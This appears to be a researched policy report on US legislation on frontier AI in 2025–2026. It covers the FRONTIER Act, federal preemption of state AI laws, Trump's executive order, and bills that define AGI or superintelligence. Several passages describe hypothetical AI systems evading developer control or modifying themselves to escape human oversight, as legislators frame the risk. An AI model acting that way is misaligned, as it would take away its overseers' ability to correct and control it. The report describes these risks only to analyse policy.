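In 2026 the main effort on AI risk moved to the House, where Obernolte and Trahan wrote a bill without mandatory federal tests. They released it on 4 June as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before introducing a bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is 269 pages long and also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Days before the release, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

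The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. Twice a year, an outside auditor licensed by CAISI would check whether each company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The draft would also write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it through 2029. CAISI would evaluate AI systems, but would rely on public information, the auditors' reports and whatever companies volunteered.

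Industry, civil society and labor groups criticized the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Several safety groups objected mainly to its three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but said it fell short of what was needed.

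On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). It uses the same 10^26-operation threshold as S. 2938 but places heavier duties on bigger companies. Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, said it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revenue and spending figures below cover the previous three years.

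| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Main duties in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a risk plan; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
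| More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also hire a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

For companies in the middle group, the yearly auditor would check only whether the company followed its own plan. A company could pass by writing an easy plan, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The licensed organizations that assess the largest companies would do a more demanding job, but those companies would choose and pay them, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies. An assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules, and an organization could lose its license if models it verified prove too dangerous. An advantage of S. 2938 is that the government's own testers would have no such incentive,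 but they would need a budget and enough skilled people.

Unlike S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable if the secretary made a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Companies could ask for a hearing and then challenge a final order in court. In return, they would get some protection from improvised intervention, because no other official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route.

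If the Seattle company were among the largest developers, it would answer to a licensed assessor under this bill. No federal official would test the model before release, and if the assessor missed the nerve agent problem, Commerce might never learn of it. If the assessor found the problem and judged the risk imminent, the assessor would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, who could then suspend the model. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department might be more likely to find the problem, but it couldn't order the company to fix it.

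| | S. 2938 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models or safeguards | Energy Department | Organizations licensed by CAISI | Auditors, plus organizations licensed by Commerce for the largest developers |
| Does it cover internal use? | Only if the department asks | Yes, in the published plan | Yes, in plans, assessments and emergency orders |
| Ordinary fine | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | Up to $1 million a day for each violation |
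| End date | Seven years | Three years for the published plans | None |

A bill that combined the two approaches would answer more of the objections than either does alone. The government would test the models itself and have the power to act on the results. The FRONTIER Act goes partway toward this. Before making a final finding of imminent risk, the secretary would have to apply any test methods the department had published, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any.

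The FRONTIER Act's timing is also a weakness. Its limits on state laws would apply as soon as it became law, but the largest companies would not have to hire an assessor until at least a year after Commerce licensed the first one. In the proposal it reviewed, the Institute for Security and Technology saw the same danger that state rules could disappear before the federal system was working.

The House sent H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action as of September 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require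 disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, which is close to what MIRI wanted S. 2938 to cover. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

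## The 2025 attempts to bar state AI laws

In the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan paired limits on state AI laws with federal duties for developers. Republican leaders had tried in 2025 to block state AI laws without offering much in return. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of that summer's tax and spending bill, and the Senate struck it 99 to 1. In the autumn, House leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defense bill, but they dropped the idea before either chamber voted on it. President Trump then targeted state AI laws by executive order.

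### The case for one national rule

An AI company usually sells the same model in every state, so it has to follow every state's laws. Thierer, who had testified about DeepSeek that spring, warned of a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws", according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Most of those were only bills. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Still, 131 new laws in a year is a lot for a small company to keep up with.

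The argument for barring state AI laws is strongest where one state in effect governs people outside its borders. A developer can't easily train one model for Colorado and another for Ohio, so a strict law in one state can set the rules for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in 2026, it objected that the state's AI law applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

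Supporters also argued that conflicting rules hurt small companies most, since large ones can afford compliance staff. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use for it. A company can't solve that problem by following the strictest law. But those are online safety laws, and a count of AI bills doesn't show how many conflict in this way.

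CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on his assumption that preemption would speed up adoption.

Finally, supporters appealed to competition with China, as the sponsors of the chip bills had. On this argument, Chinese developers gain if compliance slows American ones. Sacks wrote in March 2026 that 50 state regimes "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Cruz, in his committee's talking points, accused the states of "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". The argument is weak on the size of the effect, because by Sacks's own account the country still had its lead after states had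 enacted more than 100 AI laws in a year.

### The case for leaving the states alone

Marsha Blackburn gave the opponents' main reason in a floor speech on the morning of 1 July 2025. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She cited online privacy legislation, the No Fakes Act, which would protect people from unauthorized digital copies of their voice and appearance, and the COPIED Act, on marking AI-generated content. Congress had passed none of them, and the states had passed laws of their own. She was exaggerating slightly, since Trump had signed the Take It Down Act six weeks earlier.

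Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed state and city laws at risk from the moratorium. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects singers from imitations of their voices. Seventeen states let residents opt out of automated profiling, and San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis ban software that helps landlords set rents together. Other states let candidates sue over deepfakes in political advertisements, or limit how their own agencies use AI. Cantwell also thought the moratorium would discourage new laws, because legislatures have little reason to pass laws they can't enforce.

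Many of the objectors were Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson asking them to drop the provision. Forty state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also opposed it, according to Inside Privacy. So did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the provision would end the states' freedom to experiment. In Texas, Cruz's home state, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have put the state's share of the money at risk, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

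A moratorium could also have made a federal law less likely. Companies that face many sets of state rules have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single standard. A ten-year freeze on state enforcement would have removed much of that reason. The 2026 House bills, which limit state laws in exchange for audits and published risk plans, suggest that state laws gave Congress bargaining power.

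Supporters of the moratorium, including the trade association TechNet, replied that a pause would help Congress write national rules. The underlying disagreement was about whether Congress would act during the pause, and its record on privacy favored the opponents.

### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on 13 May 2025. The House passed it on 22 May as part of H.R. 1, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House text barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

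The definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to include credit scores and software that ranks job applicants. It covered any computation based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

To escape the ban, a state law had to meet all of these conditions:

- its main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or to speed up permits, purchasing and similar procedures
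- it put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design rule or civil liability, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law treated comparable software the same way
- any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems

The drafters joined the exemption's conditions with "and", so a law would have had to meet all of them. On a literal reading, an ordinary consumer protection law would not have qualified, because its main purpose isn't to help companies deploy AI. A state could have replied that such a law doesn't regulate AI at all, and the courts would have had to decide.

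Shortly before the House vote, drafters added an exemption that kept any provision with a criminal penalty enforceable. By Cantwell's reading, a prosecutor could still charge someone who spread a sexually explicit deepfake, but in many states the victim could no longer sue.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on X in June that she hadn't known about the moratorium when she voted for H.R. 1 and would have voted against the bill if she had. The bill passed the House by one vote, so her opposition could have defeated it unless party leaders had found another supporter.

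### Broadband money and the Byrd Rule

The moratorium had little connection to the federal budget. The House had placed it beside $500 million for AI and new computer systems at the Commerce Department, but stopping a state from enforcing its laws doesn't spend or raise federal money, so senators could probably have used the Byrd Rule to strike it from a reconciliation bill.

Cruz's committee therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Its version, released on 5 June, added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), and a state could get a share only if it paused its AI rules, according to Roll Call (2025). Congress had given BEAD about $42 billion in 2021 to improve internet access in 56 states and territories (Poynter, 2025).

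The dispute was over which money the condition covered. Split evenly among the states and territories, the new $500 million comes to about $9 million each, and the whole $42.45 billion to about $758 million each. A state could turn down $9 million to keep its AI laws, but few governors would give up $758 million, especially in rural states. The committee's first text would have let the Commerce Department take back BEAD grants already committed to states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025).

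The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, first cleared the provision on 21 June. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz's staff had by then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". The parliamentarian reopened her review the following week after Democrats and others objected that the text still covered the older broadband money. She cleared it again on 27 June, provided that the condition applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz said that "the issue is settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

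On 30 June, with senators already voting on amendments, Cantwell said that the latest text could still put all $42.45 billion at stake, and Cruz denied it. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, gave Cantwell some support in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. They concluded that a court would most likely read the text as covering all the BEAD money, and noted that the problem remained in that afternoon's version.

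They also found that private companies could probably enforce the pause. The text barred states that took the money from enforcing AI laws, and it did not limit the penalty to losing the grant. Courts had interpreted similar wording in the 1978 airline deregulation law as allowing companies to sue. An AI company could therefore have sued to block a state's law, or used the pause as a defense when the state sued it.

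The parliamentarian had ruled out a condition on the whole program, which states would have found hard to refuse. Cruz could still attach a condition to $500 million under the Byrd Rule, but that gave most states little reason to give up their laws.

### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

On the weekend of 28–29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a milder version. It cut the pause to five years, kept the condition on the $500 million, and exempted "generally applicable" laws on several subjects Blackburn cared about, including children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's voice or likeness. Those laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden".

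| | House, 22 May | Senate Commerce Committee, June | Blackburn–Cruz, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
| How it would bind states | Direct ban on enforcement | Condition on new broadband money; the parties disputed whether it reached the old money too | Condition on the new broadband money |
| State laws that would survive | Laws that help AI spread; criminal provisions | Laws that treat AI like other technology, by Cruz's account | General laws on the listed subjects, if they did not burden AI unduly |

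The main problem was the wording about burdens. Blackburn wanted to protect laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers simulated voices as well as real ones. A company could have argued in court that the act was not generally applicable, or that it burdened AI too heavily. The Institute for Law & AI warned that the phrase would lead to lawsuits without reliably protecting such laws, but Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, thought the longer exemption made the laws more likely to survive.

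Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn signaled support on Sunday and withdrew it late Monday night, saying the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

She then joined Cantwell, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican, on an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it early on 1 July, during 27 hours of nearly continuous voting on amendments. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. The Senate passed H.R. 1 without the moratorium later that day, by 51 votes to 50, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

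### What the 99–1 vote measured

Cruz voted to strike his own provision, so the vote doesn't measure how many senators opposed preemption. The deal had already collapsed by then. According to Axios, Cruz proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of who supported it, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Republicans who favored the moratorium could either join the winning side or cast a futile vote that future opponents could use against them.

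A better estimate comes from the positions senators had taken before the deal collapsed. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had been the most outspoken Republican opponents, and Collins cosponsored the amendment. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus agreed with them, 52 senators wanted to remove the provision and 48 were willing to keep it. If Blackburn had sided with Cruz, the count would have been 51 to 49, and persuading one more senator would have saved the five-year version. The moratorium would probably still have lost, but by only a few votes.

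Opponents also objected to different things, some to the risk to broadband money and others to the breadth of the ban. Cantwell said removing the ban would give the Senate time to write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers", so she was not opposed to federal rules. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for federal preemption of state AI laws. The vote does show that almost no senator thought a ban without a federal standard was worth defending on the record.

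### The defense bill

Supporters next looked to the FY2026 defense authorization bill (NDAA). On 17 November 2025 House Republican leaders were reportedly considering adding preemption to it, according to the Center for American Progress' *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*. The Byrd Rule doesn't apply to the defense bill, so supporters could have written a direct ban without tying it to broadband grants. But ending Senate debate on the bill normally takes 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, and several had opposed the moratorium in the summer, so supporters would have needed more than seven Democrats.

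Neither chamber's version of the defense bill preempted state AI laws, so leaders would have had to add preemption in the final negotiations, after which members can only accept or reject the whole bill. That would have spared Republicans another separate vote on state AI laws, but it would also have given opponents in both parties a reason to hold up the defense bill.

More than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a bar on state AI laws. Faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions sent their own, according to MacKenzie in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a release from Americans for Responsible Innovation. A coalition of technology companies supported the bar, with Sacks's backing. On 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, but that leaders were "still looking at other places", according to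 Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Congress never voted on the autumn attempt, so it is weaker evidence of members' views than the summer one. Scalise blamed the choice of bill, which is consistent with either a lack of votes or a wish not to delay the defense bill. The two problems were most likely connected, since a provision with solid support in both parties would not have threatened the defense bill.

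### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, nine days after Scalise's remarks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats all the supporters' arguments. Trump complained of 50 regulatory regimes that make compliance harder "particularly for start-ups" and of states that regulate beyond their borders, and he said the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He also argued that states were forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, a claim that had been less prominent in the summer. His example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

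A president can't cancel a state law. Congress can override one, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it the power, with the courts settling disputes. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days. Trump therefore told federal agencies to use the powers they already had:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
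- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks.
- All agencies had to consider making discretionary grants depend on states not passing such laws or not enforcing them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
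- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.

The broadband condition was a smaller version of the one the Senate had struck in July, and Trump imposed it without Congress. He also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill could not override state laws on child safety, data centers or the states' own use of AI. Those exceptions applied only to the bill, not to the task force's lawsuits.

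### What agencies and courts did with the order

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. In May the Commerce Department's list, the FTC's statement and the FCC's proceeding were stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The list and the statement had been due on 11 March. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the FCC's effort, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

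The first court test came in Colorado, whose 2024 law would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and health care to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and on 24 April the Justice Department announced that it was joining the case. The department argued that the law threatened the country's position as "the global AI leader" and would burden small businesses (Prentzel 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI*). Its legal claim, which had little to do with the patchwork argument, was that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

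No judge ruled on the claim. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the replacement, but they were probably not its only cause, because Colorado had postponed the original law from February to June 2026 before Trump signed his order.

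On 1 July, 16 weeks after its deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that would treat a state law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" wherever the law conflicts with federal regulation. By then Colorado had repealed the law that the proposal singled out (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, so the FTC's view would matter only if judges found it persuasive.

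In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of people without their consent. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The case weakens the administration's assurances that it would leave child and consumer protections alone, since laws of this kind were among those Blackburn and Cantwell had worried about. In late November Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a law.

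### AGI and catastrophic risk in the debate

Neither side said much about AGI or catastrophic risk in 2025. The bills Blackburn named in her speech dealt with privacy, performers' rights and labels for AI content. None of the state laws Cantwell listed dealt with AI systems escaping control or helping someone build a weapon. Carson's organization had supported Hawley's testing bill partly because superhuman AI might be dangerous, but when Congress dropped preemption in December, he spoke of safeguards that "protect kids, workers, and families".

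Greene came closest to the subject. In the same post on X, she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. Her argument from uncertainty could apply equally to deepfakes or AGI.

Timing partly explains the silence. No state had a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models until September 2025, when California enacted one requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. There was no such law to defend in June, but by November preemption could have blocked California's. None of the exceptions in the Blackburn–Cruz deal or in Trump's order covers such a law. The order also directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, a provision that could be used against California's law.

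Supporters of preemption described the race with China as one for economic and technological leadership. Trump's order mentions "dominance" twice and never mentions AGI. Hawley opposed the moratorium even though he had proposed cutting nearly all AI ties with China. Distrust of large technology companies apparently mattered more to him and Blackburn than competition with China.

### Congress returns to preemption in 2026

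On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework that would bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws to protect children and consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, but it had not become law by the end of November. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected that the three-year freeze in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was "a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would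 still require companies to follow any stricter state law, though some had asked for one rule in all 50 states.

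## Where bill text names AGI or superintelligence

At least five texts from the 119th Congress name artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. All five date from July 2025 or later, and one became law. The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act don't mention AGI, and neither side said much about it in the 2025 fight over state AI laws.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed a Pentagon committee on AGI in *S. 2604* (2025), and Congress enacted a revised version as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed requiring the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add the requirement to the House draft of the next defense bill. That September Senator Bernie Sanders,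 a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed banning superintelligence.

| Text | Sponsor and date | Term and definition | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 | Rounds, 31 July 2025 | AGI: has the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | Prepare the Pentagon for AGI | Stayed in committee; a revised version became law |
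| S. 2938 | Hawley and Blumenthal, 29 September 2025 | Superintelligence: matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works alone for long periods, and might change itself and escape control | Test advanced AI and advise Congress | No committee vote by the end of 2025 |
| Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA | Enacted 18 December 2025 | AGI: no definition | Prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including AGI | Law |
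| Amendment to the FY2027 NDAA | Harrigan, June 2026 | AGI: matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains | Create an AGI Preparedness Initiative | Offered; unclear whether it got a vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence: exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced |

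The list comes from bills already known to touch on the subject and from three phrase searches of a web and news index, not from a full-text search of Congress.gov, so it favors bills that somebody wrote about and could miss a clause deep inside a long bill. It could also easily miss bills that describe AGI in other words. The searches found no bill from the 118th Congress, but one may exist.

### How S. 2938 defines superintelligence

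Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 describes AGI without using the term. Its "sense of Congress" section states that AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" and that the country therefore needs a testing program. The section would not be binding, but senators who voted for the bill would endorse a strong claim about where the technology is going.

The bill does define "artificial superintelligence". A system qualifies if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

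- It can work effectively on its own for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could change or improve its own functions in ways that might escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition a system only has to match people on most tasks. Their definition is closer to AGI with autonomy and a dangerous capacity to change itself.

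The wording on self-modification is loose. A system would only have to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" get around its operators, so officials wouldn't have to show that it had ever done so. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to meet it, so a developer couldn't avoid the label by leaving out simple software that lets the model run for days.

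This looseness would cause little legal trouble, because no company's duties depend on the definition. The testing requirement depends on computing power, not on what a system can do. The Energy Department would use the definition when advising Congress on whether the systems it tested could become superintelligent. If that seemed likely, the department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization". A Republican senator wanted officials to study that idea, though Congress would still have to pass a law to take over a company.

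### How the AGI committee became the AI Futures Steering Committee

Rounds's bill, S. 2604, was much more favorable to AGI. It would have set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee to plan how the Pentagon could adopt the technology and defend against rivals that had it. The bill was referred to the Armed Services Committee and went no further, according to the bill tracker WTFVote (*119-s2604*, 2025), but most of its text reappears in Section 1535. An earlier version of the defense bill also defined AGI in the same words as Rounds's bill, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026).

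House and Senate negotiators on the NDAA removed AGI from the name of a proposed Defense Department steering committee and rewrote its duties. DefenseScoop still used the term in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
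| Deadline to set it up | 1 April 2026 | Same |
| Members | 13 senior Pentagon officials, plus representatives the secretary chooses | Same |
| Overall policy | Not required | Policy on evaluating, adopting and governing systems beyond any that exist, and reducing their risks, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI |
| Forecasts | Current trajectory of technologies that would support AGI | Forecasts over several time horizons of technologies that could enable AGI |
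| Rival states | Their progress toward the goal of AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Military effects | Applications and implications of AGI | Effects of adding "advanced or general purpose" AI to Pentagon systems, especially on commanders |
| Adoption strategy | For AGI, with guardrails, goals, partnerships with companies, and funding such as loans or purchase commitments | For advanced or general purpose AI, with guardrails, human override, resources and goals |
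| Defense | Strategies to counter AGI | Strategies to counter AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Report to Congress | 31 January 2027, public except for any classified annex | Same |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | Same |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |

Section 1535 requires more attention to risk than Rounds's bill did. He had asked for "ethical and policy guardrails" but devoted more of the adoption strategy to funding and acquiring AGI. Negotiators gave the committee a less dramatic name and dropped the loans and purchase commitments. They also added technical guardrails and told the committee to consider how people could override an AI system and keep "appropriate human decision making".

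The committee's work also became less specific to AGI. Four of its six duties still name AGI, but the two on military effects and adoption refer to "advanced or general purpose" AI, which includes ordinary chatbots. Basumallik and colleagues describe these two duties as covering AGI, which is fair because any AGI would be advanced. But Pentagon officials could also fulfill them by writing mainly about software they already use.

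The missing definition gives officials similar freedom. DefenseScoop cited IBM's description of AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at "any task". Rounds required only "most cognitive tasks", a test that a system could meet years before it met IBM's. A committee using IBM's definition could report that AGI was far off while one using Rounds's called it an urgent problem, even if they agreed about the technology. The ambiguity matters less in a law that only orders a study than it would in one that imposed penalties. Leaving out the definition also let Congress avoid settling a disputed question and kept later bills from copying a bad answer.

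The committee's thirteen members are busy officials who may not do much with this mandate. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the military services. They have the authority to change policy, but Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave them no dedicated staff or budget and that they might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce that the committee exists, and by 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that it had met the April deadline.

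In March 2026 Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee and suggested that it focus on competition with China. Hegseth's AI strategy, which Kraus quotes, claims that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Officials who follow that strategy will probably put more work into the committee's adoption duties than into risk reduction.

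### What members said about AGI

Some House members made bolder statements about AGI than any of the 2025 bills contain. On 25 June 2025, five weeks before Rounds introduced his bill, the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on AI competition with China. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that four of the 14 members who spoke used the term AGI or superintelligence: Democrats Krishnamoorthi, Ritchie Torres of New York and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, and Republican Neal Dunn of Florida.

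Krishnamoorthi was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its machine army as a form of AGI that had "broken loose from human control". He warned that China was making an "all-out push" for AGI, but said that AI from either China or the US "should not be released until we know it is safe".

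Torres called for AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" because he expected that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else. Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of such a system and create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She ran out of time and requested written answers.

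Several members discussed the subject without using the terms. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, described AI that would soon do its own research and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control", which is close to part of the definition in S. 2938. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. One witness, Jack Clark of Anthropic, replied that car companies had sold more cars by making them safer. Another, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, said that safety could "absolutely" come at the expense of speed.

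People who follow AI risk were impressed by the hearing. Thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that Peter Wildeford called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* praised a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", but noted that the hearing was mostly about beating China.

The bills that members promoted that day were narrower than their warnings. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models. The searches found no sign that Krishnamoorthi ever introduced the AGI Safety Act. Moolenaar also promoted the Chip Security Act as a way to stop China from diverting American technology and did not mention AGI.

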